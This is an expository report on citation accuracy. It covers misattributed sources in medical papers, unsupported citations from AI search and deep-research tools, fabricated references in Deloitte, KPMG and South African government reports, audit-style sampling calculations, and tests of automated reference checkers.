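A checker who opened the letter might well have passed the typical citation, because the article and the letter both said that addiction was rare. To object, the checker would have had to notice that the letter covered hospital patients and then ask whether the article was about other people. Peer reviewers often complain that the right passage is hard to find, but that can't explain why so many of these citations got through, since the letter takes less than a minute to read. The letter was harder to get before journals put their archives online, and some authors probably copied the claim from one another.

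One notorious letter can't show how often authors misuse sources in general. Baethge and Jergas left studies of single papers out of their analysis because researchers tend to pick papers that people have misused. The letter does show how long a misattribution can last and how serious its effects may be. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* quotes Leung's co-author David Juurlink and his colleagues, who believe that the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. Citations increased sharply after the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in the mid-1990s, but counting them can't separate their influence from that of the drug's marketing, which may also have encouraged people to cite the letter.

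The journal added an editor's note to the letter in 2017. By September 2026, Google Scholar listed more than 1,700 citations of it. Google Scholar probably covers more kinds of document than Leung's count did, and many of the newer citations presumably use the letter as a cautionary example.

### Unsupported citations in AI answers

AI systems that search the web make the same kinds of error, apparently more often. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested public search and deep research tools from companies such as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Perplexity, and found that 40% to 80% of their citations were accurate, depending on the system. Onweller and colleagues found a similar range for frontier models. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a research agent small enough to run on a personal device did no better, and about 42% of its cited claims lacked support even with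 the best settings. Its citations were more faithful when it could read past each source's abstract.

In a deep research system, several AI agents pass material to one another, and a claim can lose its source on the way. Typically, one agent searches for pages and summarises them, another writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator agent assembles the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested three open-source systems on 20 research questions. They checked whether each sampled sentence followed from the material given to the agent that wrote it, and whether it had the right citations.

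Agents that summarised one document at a time had error rates from 0.9% to 14.9%. Agents that combined material had much higher rates. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, the agent that wrote the notes made a mistake in 70.8% of its sentences, and the orchestrator made one in 30.9%. Hirsch and colleagues traced the errors in AI-Q's final reports and found that 84.7% began with the orchestrator. Only about 31% of the orchestrator's errors were claims with no basis in its material. The rest were citation mistakes, such as a sentence that combined two sources but cited one, or that had no citation.

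These figures therefore cover more than misattribution, but the errors they count still make checking harder. A checker who opens the cited page and doesn't find the claim can't tell whether the model made it up or took it from a different page. The checker then has to search for the source or delete a sentence that may be true. Losses between agents may also help explain why support fell in Onweller and colleagues' test when the models did more searching.

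The measured rate of unsupported citations depends heavily on who or what judges them. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, had five software checkers assess the same AI answers to scientific questions. The most lenient checker classed about 3% of the citations as unsupported and the strictest about 18%, mostly because strict checkers rejected sound citations. Software can also be too lenient. In *InsightRAG* (2026), researchers checked 24 citations by hand and disagreed with the software on four, and the software was more lenient each time.

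The highest error rates for AI are thus probably exaggerated, and they are at best roughly comparable with the 17% for medical articles because people judged those. Web-searching AI still seems likely to misattribute claims more often than medical authors do, since most of the AI error rates are well above 17%. A firm answer would require the same judges to assess both kinds of text without knowing which was which.

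### How far human judges agree

Software checkers are tested against human judgement. Usually, two people judge each citation independently and settle disagreements by discussion or with a third person. Hirsch and colleagues used this method to test their own software on 50 sentences. Two graduate students gave each sentence one of six labels, such as "hallucination" or "insufficient citations", and a third person decided when they disagreed. Agreement between the first two, before the third person's decisions, was a kappa of 0.71. In the medical studies that reported a kappa, the average was 0.73 and the range was 0.61 to 0.96.

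Statisticians usually describe such values as good agreement, but they leave a lot of room for dispute over which citations are bad. If two judges each flag the same share *p* of citations, the share of one judge's flags that the other also makes is

*p* + κ(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 17% and a kappa (κ) of 0.73, this comes to 78%. An expert scored against an equally good expert would therefore appear to miss more than a fifth of the errors. Agreement is much worse on minor errors. Only one study in the 2015 analysis reported agreement on them separately, with a kappa of 0.26. At that kappa, two judges who each flagged 8% of citations for minor errors would agree on only about a third of their flags.

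Judges sometimes disagree about a citation because they follow different conventions, not because one of them read carelessly. Suppose an article states that psychiatrists have long debated a question and cites three papers. Jergas and Baethge would accept the citation if those papers were examples of the debate. A stricter judge would want a source stating that the debate has gone on for a long time. A checker who follows either rule could be marked wrong by a scorer who follows the other.

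A detection rate for misattributed citations means little without the rate at which the judges agreed on which citations were misattributed. Scoring checkers only on citations where all the judges agreed would make the scores more reliable, but it would also remove the hard cases and make checkers look better than they are.

No published experiment seems to have measured how many misattributed citations people find when they check a text against its sources. *CiteME* tested a different skill, finding the work that an excerpt cites. The only timing data comes from Hirsch and colleagues, whose annotators needed about ten minutes per sentence. At that pace, checking 60 claims would take ten hours, compared with the three to four hours estimated earlier from other tasks. But the annotators had to look through everything the AI agent had received, not just one cited source.

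Such an experiment would take fairly little work because researchers doing the medical audits have already found the errors in hundreds of published articles. They could give some of those articles and their sources to editors, then record how many errors the editors find and how long it takes them.

### Quotation marks removed, description unchanged

In court, a misattribution can survive even after the other side has found it. In a letter to the lawyers, Will (2026) recounted the events in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. The plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026. Five days later, the defendants told the court that it contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, replied the next day that he had revised the brief with an AI tool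 and had not verified the citations, and he filed a corrected version.

The correction removed the quotation marks from the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the new brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for others) almost always have a financial stake in the organisations they serve. According to Will, that principle does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about using company money for personal benefit.

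The edit made the errors harder to detect because it left no exact words to search for. Someone had to read *Perconti* to discover that it didn't contain the principle. The defendants' lawyers did so and sent the court a list of the remaining errors. Rollo objected that they should have raised the matter with him first, and insisted that the cited cases were real and supported his arguments.

Will ruled for the plaintiffs on the fees in February but left the citation question open. In July she ordered Rollo to explain why he had removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed statements, and whether he had read the decisions himself before filing the correction. He and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, apologised and asked her not to impose sanctions, as Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports.

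In November, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026). Rollo had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and had filed the brief without checking their work. The firm escaped a penalty because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review anything AI produced, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. Will didn't order Rollo to take another course, since he had already completed several and helped run the firm's own training.

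## Checking a sample of the footnotes in a consultancy or government report

Usually no opposing lawyer goes through the footnotes of a long report from a consultancy or government department. The publisher can check every reference before publication or save time by checking a sample. Three recent reports with bad references show what reviewers let through and what a small sample could have found.

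### Three reports that passed review

In July 2025 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte gave Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) a review of the computer system that the country uses to penalise welfare recipients. In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said that after finishing the review, the team gave AI tools its source list and draft citations and asked them to complete the citations in a standard format. It said the staff, whose training stressed checking AI output against the sources, reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. The errors arose in what looked like a clerical step at the end, so checking the sources earlier would not have exposed them.

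Chris Rudge, a welfare academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem when he found more than a dozen fabricated points attributed to his colleagues, according to Accounting Times. A journalist then sent the department a list of four suspect works, according to files that DEWR released. Two were books credited to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they did not exist. The third was an article that nobody could find. The fourth had the right author, journal, volume and issue for a real article by Terry Carney, but an invented title. Deloitte had cited it to justify a principle of software design, but the real article argued against excessive conditions on welfare.

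Deloitte's Chief Risk Officer then directed a full review, which led to a corrected version in September. RealKM (2025) reports that this version omitted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. DigiconAsia reports that Rudge had identified up to 20 fictitious references. In its notice accompanying the new version, DEWR (2025) mentioned only "a small number of corrections".

KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents in October 2025. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that only five of its 45 citations accurately identified a real source. Another 28 had an altered title or other false details, and 12 were too vague to trace. Many of the altered titles were loose paraphrases, so a reader could still find the page that KPMG probably meant. Paraphrasing a title is less serious than inventing a book, and GPTZero has a commercial interest in counting it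 as a hallucination.

Many of the sources also didn't support KPMG's claims. Of the 33 sources GPTZero could identify, it judged that 12 supported the text, seven partly supported it and 14 did not. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release for the claim that a Japanese railway used AI agents, but the release doesn't mention AI. By GPTZero's verdicts, only one of the 45 citations both identified its source accurately and fully supported the claim.

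It is unclear how KPMG reviewed its AI report before publication. GPTZero suspects that nobody at the firm checked the citations, but it has no direct evidence. GPTZero's automated search flagged the report, and one of its experts then examined the references. Constantin (2026) reports in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that the bank UBS, Transport for London, Britain's National Health Service and the Swiss national railway told the *Financial Times* that they disputed KPMG's account of how they use AI. KPMG withdrew the report. By the dates in AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), it had been public for more than seven months before GPTZero exposed it, and trade publications and a Czech newspaper had repeated its claims.

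South Africa's draft national policy on AI had passed a much more senior review. The Cabinet approved it on 25 March and 1 April 2026, according to African News Agency, and the government published it on 10 April. ITWeb credits the news outlet News24 with discovering that some of the cited academic journals were fictitious. The communications department investigated and confirmed the problem, and the government withdrew the draft on 26 April. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10% of the academic references were fictitious. Ministers approving a policy are unlikely to read its reference list and may assume that officials have already checked it.

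Outsiders exposed the errors in all three cases. These cases don't show that internal review usually fails, because a fabricated reference that a reviewer removes before publication isn't reported publicly.

### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

Financial auditors can't examine every transaction of a large company, so they also rely on samples. The American standard on audit sampling, AS 2315, gives two reasons an auditor may reach the wrong conclusion. Sampling risk is the possibility that the sample differs from the items the auditor didn't examine. Non-sampling risk covers everything else, including using the wrong test or missing a fault in an item the auditor examined.

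For a reference list, sampling risk is the chance that the references checked include none of the fabricated ones. Non-sampling risk is the chance that a checker who looks up a fabricated reference will pass it, which is one minus the detection rate.

Real audits have both kinds of problem. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of American auditors. Its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes an audit with two faults in how Deloitte tested revenue. Deloitte's sample of revenue items at one business unit was too small, which increased the sampling risk. Deloitte also failed to test any of the company's controls over the prices used to record some sales, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

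### The chance of finding at least one

Suppose a share *p* of the references are fabricated, and the checker recognises a share *s* of the fabricated ones looked up. Each random check then finds a fabricated reference with probability *ps*, and finds none with probability 1 − *ps*. The chance that *n* checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

With 2% of references fabricated, 80% detection and 20 checks, this is 1 − 0.984²⁰, or about 28%. To reach 95% confidence of finding at least one, the checker needs

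*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *ps*)

rounded up to a whole number.

| Share fabricated | Chance that 20 checks find one, perfect detection | Same, 80% detection | Checks for 95% confidence, perfect detection | Same, 80% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 15% | 299 | 373 |
| 2% | 33% | 28% | 149 | 186 |
| 5% | 64% | 56% | 59 | 74 |
| 10% | 88% | 81% | 29 | 36 |

The formula assumes a very long list. In a short list, each sound reference that the checker rules out leaves a higher share of fabricated ones among the rest, so the true chance is slightly better. For a list of *N* references with *F* fabricated, the exact chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one is

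1 − C(*N* − *F*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With six fabricated references among 300, a sample of 20 includes at least one about 34% of the time.

With imperfect detection, the checker can also fail by missing every fabricated reference in the sample. If the sample includes *k* of them, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *s*)ᵏ. The exact chance of finding at least one is therefore

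1 − Σ [C(*F*, *k*) × C(*N* − *F*, *n* − *k*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)] × (1 − *s*)ᵏ

where the sum runs over every possible *k*, starting from zero. With 80% detection, the answer for the same list is about 28%.

For this list, 95% confidence requires 117 checks if the checker recognizes every fabrication in the sample, and 147 if the checker recognizes 80% of them. Since 147 is nearly half the list, sampling when fabrications are rare saves less work than it seems to.

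Finding no fabrications in a sample is only weak evidence that the full list has none. If a checker looks up 20 of 300 references and all are sound, the list could still contain up to 40 fabricated ones at the usual 95% confidence level, even if the checker would catch every fabrication in the sample.

### What a small sample would have found

Checking a small sample of citations would have had a good chance of exposing these three reports. GPTZero classed 16 of KPMG's 45 citations as hallucinations under its strictest definition. A random sample of five would have included at least one of those 90% of the time, and a checker who recognizes 80% of the hallucinated citations they check would have caught at least one 82% of the time.

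About 10% of the academic references in the South African policy were fictitious. If a checker had looked up 20 of them, with an 80% chance of recognizing each fake, the chance of finding at least one would have been at least 81%. Deloitte's deletions show that its list had at least a dozen bad entries. If the list had 300 entries, 20 checks would have had a 57% chance of including a bad one and, with the same detection rate, a 49% chance of finding one. The chances would be higher for a shorter list. Experts in the *CiteME* test took 38 seconds to find a cited work, and at that rate 20 lookups would take about 13 minutes.

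The reports that outsiders expose are probably worse than most reports with fabricated references. AB Magazine reports that one investigation found up to 60% of the references in an EY Canada report were hallucinated. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) lists four PwC reports with fake footnotes and fabricated citations. A report with one invented reference among 300 is less likely to attract attention, and a checker who examines 20 references and recognizes 80% of the fabricated ones they examine would find it only 5% of the time. Spot checks are therefore good at catching reports with many fabrications, but they usually miss an isolated one.

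The formula also treats every fabricated reference as equally easy to recognise. In the Deloitte report, a checker who looked up the journal, volume and issue given for Carney's article would have found a real article by Carney, and might have stopped there. If the checker always works that way, a larger sample won't expose such errors.

### Why one find should trigger a full check

Correcting only the fabricated references found in the sample leaves most of the others in the report. Suppose six of 300 references are fabricated, and a checker looks up 20 and recognizes 80% of the fabricated ones among them. On average, the checker catches just over 5% of the six. If finding one leads the checker to look up every reference, with the same detection rate, the average rises to about 23%. It stays low because most samples of 20 turn up no fabricated references, so the full check never happens.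 Looking up all 300 from the start catches 80% on average.

Finding one fabricated reference should also raise the checker's estimate of how many others are fabricated. Suppose that one report in 20 has fabrications in 10% of its references and the rest have none. Before checking a report, the checker should expect 0.5% of its references to be fabricated. After finding one fabrication, the checker knows the report is one of the faulty ones and should expect about 30 in a list of 300. Real reports don't fall into two such distinct groups, but one mistake in preparing the references often affects many of them. Deloitte's team, for example, ran its whole source list through the same AI tools.

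The full check in the Deloitte case began with four works on a journalist's list. Five days later the same journalist asked DEWR about errors in court case citations, and Deloitte's own review found further mistakes. If the firm had corrected only the first four, most of the bad references would have remained.

Checking every footnote removes sampling risk but leaves non-sampling risk. A checker who recognises only 80% of fabricated references will miss about six of the 30. A second person using a different method, such as comparing authors as well as titles, could catch some of those.

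### Choosing references by suspicion or importance

Checking references at random across the whole list is a poor use of time if a checker can tell which ones are likely to be bad. Suppose 60 of the 300 references look suspicious, and these include four of the six fabricated ones. If a checker recognizes a fabricated reference 80% of the time, 20 random checks within the suspicious group would have a 72% chance of catching at least one fabrication, compared with 28% for 20 random checks across the whole list.

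The gain depends on how well the checker can spot suspicious references. Crawford's supposed books had plausible titles, so someone outside her field had little reason to doubt them. Rudge doubted the references because he knew the people named in them. A publisher could use similar knowledge by asking a specialist to read the list and mark any unfamiliar works.

A reference's importance is a separate reason to check it. The Deloitte report included a made-up quotation from a Federal Court judgment, and an error about what a court said matters more than a wrong title in a background footnote. Checking every court case and every source behind a recommendation may not find more fabrications, but it is more likely to find the ones that could do harm. Choosing footnotes at random, rather than entries in the reference list, also gives more weight to works that the report cites often, such as one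 of the nonexistent books attributed to Crawford, which appeared on five pages.

The PCAOB combines both approaches. Of the 64 Deloitte audits it inspected in 2025, it chose 48 because they seemed risky and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four. All three deficient audits came from the risky group. That is weak evidence that the PCAOB can tell which audits are deficient, because 12 random audits with the same deficiency rate as the risky group would include no deficient ones 46% of the time. In 2023, the deficiency rate was 21% both in the risky group (nine of 42 audits) and among the rest (three of 14).

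Some random checks are therefore worth keeping, because suspicion may be wrong and only a random sample allows a fair estimate of how many references are bad. The choice should be random because errors can cluster within a list. Four of the six KPMG citations numbered 35 to 40 were accurate, compared with one of the other 39, so an editor who checked only that run would have greatly overestimated the list's accuracy.

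### How often regulators find fault with audits

Auditors are a useful comparison because they are trained and paid to check, the law requires their work, and a regulator, the PCAOB, inspects it. The PCAOB records a serious deficiency when an auditor has signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it.

Thomson Reuters reports that the share of inspected Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audits with such a deficiency rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, then fell to 20% in 2024. Ho and Flook report a rate of 8% for 2025, ranging from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG. The rate for all inspected firms was much higher, at 39% in 2024, and Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a rate of 66% for audits of brokerage firms in 2025.

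The fall to 8% may reflect better auditing, more lenient inspection, or both. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that chance alone would produce such a drop only once in 14,000 times, and that the recent trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient after the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, replaced most of its board and cut its budget. Inspection findings are confidential until publication, so there is no direct evidence that anyone removed any. The PCAOB warns against comparing years because it inspects a different mix of audits each time.

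These rates can't be used as miss rates for reference checkers. An auditor can collect too little evidence about accounts that turn out to be correct, just as an editor can skip a lookup for a reference that turns out to be real. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, points out that only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. That doesn't prove the other accounts were right, because PCAOB inspectors can't examine a company's underlying books. The PCAOB also tends to select risky audits and inspects only part of each one, so its rates don't describe auditors' work as a whole. The rates do show that trained checkers under legal obligation sometimes sign off without doing enough work.

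### Frauds that auditors find first

Records of fraud provide evidence about detection. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips first exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, management review 13% and external audit 2%. External auditors checked the accounts of 83% of the victims, so they were the first to find at most about 2.4% of the frauds at the organisations they audited.

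More than half of the tips came from employees and about a third from outsiders such as customers and suppliers. These people often know something that isn't in the records an auditor samples, just as Rudge knew his colleagues' work and UBS knew how it used AI. But tips can take a long time to arrive, and the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

The 2% doesn't measure how often auditors catch fraud. ACFE's cases come from fraud examiners who investigated them, so they exclude undiscovered frauds. A tip may also have exposed a fraud that an auditor would have found later. External auditors look mainly for errors large enough to mislead investors, and many frauds are smaller than that. The median loss was $334,000 in frauds that external auditors found first and $138,000 in those that tips exposed.

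Fraud is also harder to detect than a fabricated reference in one respect, because the culprit usually tries to hide it. Only 11% of the frauds involved no attempt at concealment, whereas anyone can look up a reference in a published list. An editor who checks 20 references should therefore find a larger share of the fabricated ones among them than the auditors' 2% might suggest.

Random checks may also change how people behave before any check takes place. Frauds lasted a median of 8 months at organisations that used surprise audits, compared with 16 months at those that did not, and median losses were half as large. The organisations that used surprise audits probably had other good controls too, so the audits may not explain the whole difference. But a consultant who knows that the client will look up 20 randomly chosen references, and will reject the report if one is fabricated, has a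 reason to check the whole list first. That effect could matter more than the fabrications the sample finds, though nobody seems to have measured it for references.

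## Software that flags references for a human to judge

Software can look up every reference in a report for a few cents, so checkers don't have to rely on a small sample. A person then examines only the entries the software couldn't confirm. This makes the job much shorter but harder, because those entries mix invented works with real ones that are difficult to find.

### How a reference checker works

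RefChecker is the tool that Russinovich and colleagues used to scan conference papers. Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, the tool's documentation, describes a process with roughly five steps:

1. A language model, or a program that extracts references from PDFs, splits each entry into title, authors, year, venue and identifier.
2. The software searches for the entry in five databases, including Semantic Scholar and CrossRef.
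3. It compares the entry with the closest record. The entry becomes suspicious if there is no record, if the link is dead, if the identifier leads to a different paper, or if fewer than 60% of the authors match (for works with at least three). A year that is off by one doesn't count.
4. A language model searches the web for each suspicious entry. It has to find a page for the work itself, not just a mention in another paper's reference list. If it finds one, the software repeats the comparison using that page.
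5. The software labels each suspicious entry as a likely, uncertain or unlikely fabrication, and a person reviews the results.

The comparison in step 3 exposes altered author lists and hijacked identifiers, but it also flags trivial differences. In the documentation's sample report, the software marks as wrong a reference whose first author is given as Minh-Thang Luong, because the database has Thang Luong.

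Russinovich and colleagues spent about $0.04 per paper in one scan of a whole conference. With a key for faster access to Semantic Scholar, each reference takes one or two seconds to check, so a list of 39 takes about a minute. Checking the same list by hand takes an estimated 25 minutes.

CiteVerifier, the tool in *GhostCite*, compares only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It searches a copy of the computer science database DBLP, then Google Scholar, then the web. If nothing matches, a language model rereads the original entry in case the software garbled the title, and the search starts again. CiteVerifier flags an entry if the best match is no more than 90% similar, so a long title can differ by one or two words and still pass.

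### From one in 3,000 to 29%

*GhostCite* ran CiteVerifier on 56,381 papers published at eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The software flagged 2,530 of their 2.2 million references, and people then reviewed every flagged reference.

| Result of the manual review | References | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Real academic work | 1,301 | 51% |
| Website, blog or other non-academic source | 490 | 19% |
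| Real work with a wrong title, authors or venue | 136 | 5% |
| Work that nobody could trace | 603 | 24% |

The last two groups make up the 739 bad references, which were about one in 3,000 of the whole collection but 29% of those that people had to judge. At that rate, the low-prevalence effect seen in baggage screeners should largely disappear. The share was much lower in other audits. Only 6% of the suspicious references in *Testing Our Foundations* turned out to be fabricated, and only 4% in İlter's audit.

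The review took 16 trained research assistants about a month. At least two people checked each reference, and two researchers then went over every reference classified as bad. If the assistants had worked full-time, they would have spent about an hour on each flagged reference. They presumably worked part-time and spent less, but probably still far more than the 38 seconds that experts in the *CiteME* test needed to find a cited work.

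Some references took the reviewers a lot of work to check. One entry named a paper called "Heimdallr" at a 2021 conference, and they went through the complete proceedings to establish that no such paper existed. Another had no match in Google Scholar or DBLP, but they eventually found the paper under a much longer title.

The software still saved a lot of work. Searching for 2.2 million titles by hand at 38 seconds each would take one full-time checker about 23,000 hours, or roughly 13 years. Scanning all 56,381 papers at RefChecker's price would cost about $2,300, so human review accounts for most of the expense.

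### Bad references the software passed

To find out what CiteVerifier had missed, the researchers checked 400 of the references it had accepted, and all were sound. But with a sample that small, the true rate of bad references could still be as high as 0.75% at the 95% confidence level. Among 2.2 million references, that would be about 16,000 bad ones, compared with the 739 the audit found.

Another audit suggests that CiteVerifier raised few false alarms partly because it missed many bad references. *GhostCite* found a bad reference in 1.61% of the 2025 papers, or about 235 papers across all eight conferences. Russinovich and colleagues found at least two likely fabrications in roughly one in 20 NeurIPS 2025 papers, which would be about 260 papers from that conference alone. Some of those may be false alarms, and RefChecker also counts real titles with largely wrong author lists, but the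 gap seems too wide for these to explain all of it.

### Accuracy in 2026 tests

Three studies measured both kinds of mistake. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr ran five tools on 104 references from three documents. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested language models and their own multi-agent system on 3,356 references from real manuscripts, 467 of them bad. *HALLMARK* used references to machine-learning papers, and most of the bad ones were altered versions of real entries. The single models in the *HALLMARK* rows below had no access to search.

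| Study | Checker | Bad references flagged | Sound references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badalova and Mayr | RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| | CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| | Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| | HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| | HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |
| Shi and colleagues | Their own system | 95% | 5% |
| | GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
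| *HALLMARK* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 77% | 23% |
| | Database software, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% |

RefChecker's 51% probably includes mild warnings, so the tool may perform better than that figure suggests. When Russinovich and colleagues used it on conference papers, it usually labelled fewer than 1% of references as likely hallucinations. HalRef flagged sound references as often as bad ones, perhaps because it was designed for PDFs in the layout of one group of conferences.

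A false-alarm rate on one set of references doesn't reliably predict the rate on another. Shi and colleagues also built a second set by altering real references, and GPT-5.2 flagged none of its 3,586 sound references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite, wrongly flagging 94% of the sound references in the second set but only 26% of those from real manuscripts. They also found that models didn't reliably search the web even when told to, which may explain part of the difference. Their own system did well on both sets, though this report includes no independent test of it.

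Even the same model can give different results on the same references. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of the sound references in *HALLMARK* in May 2026 and 15% in September. A journal that tests a checker once can't assume it will perform the same a few months later.

Giving a model access to databases can also make it flag more real references as bad. With a lookup tool, Sonnet 4.6 flagged 99% of the bad references, but its false alarms rose from 13% to 43%. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although every database lacks some real works. The two-stage method in the table's last row avoids most of these false alarms. Ordinary software settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the model. Its 99% detection rate and 4% false alarm rate are a best case, because the researchers developed the first stage alongside the test.

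At these rates, Opus 4.7 would raise about six false alarms on a manuscript with 39 sound references, and the two-stage method would raise one or two. A model working from memory flags real papers it doesn't recognise, and a person can clear most of those in under a minute with a title search. False alarms from software that has already searched several databases and the web take longer to clear, because a title search won't settle them.

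If 2% of references are bad, one in every six to ten references flagged by the best checkers in *HALLMARK*, excluding those built alongside it, is actually bad. For the least selective checkers, fewer than one in 35 flagged references is bad.

### A legal test with misrepresented cases

All of these tools check whether a work exists and whether its details are right, but not whether it supports the claim. Liu and colleagues at Princeton tested that too, using American court cases. Their test, LePhantomCite, has 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs, half of them with inserted errors, and 300 statements that language models wrote about what a court decided.

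The main system was an agent based on GPT-5. It could take up to 30 steps for each excerpt to search a free legal database and the web, open opinions and look for passages in them. In the results Liu and colleagues first published, the agent found all of the non-existent cases, 97% of the mismatched case names, 84% of the misrepresented cases and 83% of the altered quotations. It found only 18% of the wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

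Compared with the earlier paper, their later one gives a similar figure for misrepresented cases (83%) and higher figures for altered quotations (95%) and wrong page references (53%). Only 41% of the flags were correct, even though about a quarter of the citations in the test were bad. That share would be even smaller in real briefs, where errors are rarer.

Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, was more selective than the GPT-5 agent. It was correct in 76% of its flags but found only 63% of the errors, while the GPT-5 agent found 84%. A law clerk using Opus 4.8 would waste less time on sound citations but would miss more than a third of the errors unless they also checked the unflagged citations.

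Full briefs would also be harder for the agent than excerpts. The median excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000. Even on excerpts, the agent reached its 30-step limit in 29.5% of cases, and running out of steps caused more than a third of its misses in the categories the researchers examined.

Even so, 83% is the most encouraging detection rate for misattributed citations in any of these tests, and there is no comparable figure for human checkers. The rate may not carry over to science, where judging whether a paper supports a claim often depends on details of the study. Many of the inserted errors also changed the court's holding outright, which is easier to detect than a missing qualification.

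### Why 13 models averaged 38%

*GhostCite* reports a far worse result for language models. The researchers gave 13 models 100 references, half of them bad, and asked whether each was accurate. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Only Baidu's ERNIE scored above 50%, and it did so by rejecting 94 of the 100 references.

Part of the explanation is that the models received one entry at a time and had to give a verdict in a single response. The researchers turned on web search through a third-party service but warn that this may not have activated the companies' own search tools. The GPT-5 agent in LePhantomCite, by contrast, could look up a case, read the opinion and search again.

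But poor access to search can't explain the whole gap, because the single models in *HALLMARK* had no search either. By that paper's published rates, Claude Opus 4.7 judged about 88% of the references correctly and the older GPT-5.1 about 72%, compared with 36% for GPT-5 in *GhostCite*.

The choice of references probably mattered more. *HALLMARK* drew its sound references mainly from leading machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023, and the models' training data probably included many of those papers. The *GhostCite* references came from its audit. If the researchers took them from the flagged entries, the sound ones were works that the software had failed to find, while some of the bad ones were references to famous papers with small errors. One of these, a wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix, appears in 16 papers in the audit. A model that judged by familiarity would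 tend to reject the obscure real works and accept the wrong titles of famous papers, and so score below 50%.

The prompt also required models to accept a reference only if the title, authors, year and venue were all accurate, so a model could reject a real work over a small discrepancy.

An ordinary reference list is easier to check than the *GhostCite* set and harder than the *HALLMARK* one. The 38% figure is therefore a reason not to trust a chatbot's verdict on a doubtful reference pasted into it, but it doesn't fairly measure software that searches databases first. The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.8, and more recent models may do better.

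### False accusations

A flag suggests that a named author has cited a work that doesn't exist. In the *GhostCite* audit, human review found that 76% of the flagged entries referred to something real, so without review those authors would have been wrongly accused. *HALLMARK* says ICLR reported a significant rate of false positives from the automated checker it used on its 2026 submissions.

Many false flags fall on genuine works that are missing from the databases. The GPT-5 agent wrongly flagged 25% of the genuine citations in LePhantomCite that the free legal database lacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. GPT-5 often searched for the case elsewhere, whereas Gemini tended to treat a missing record as proof that the case was invented. People who cite obscure cases, books or reports are therefore more likely to be falsely accused than people who cite well-known papers.

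Models may also flag valid references more often when the cited papers are new. *HALLMARK* found that GPT-5.1 flagged 76% of valid references to works from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41% for older works. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no increase.

Rao and colleagues found that their link-checking tool couldn't determine whether 10% to 20% of the links in AI answers were real, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. When they opened 600 of these links in an ordinary browser, 89% were live or led to a page that had only blocked the software, so a checker that treated every such link as fake would usually be wrong.

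Human review doesn't remove every false accusation. *GhostCite* acknowledges that some of its 603 untraceable works may be internal or restricted papers that outsiders can't find. A publisher can reduce the harm by asking the author for a copy before deciding, since an author who has read the paper can usually supply it.

### Invented works in Google Scholar

Checking a reference against a database works only if the database excludes invented publications, and Google Scholar now includes some. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports a steep rise since 2024 in the share of references that match no real publication and appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them.

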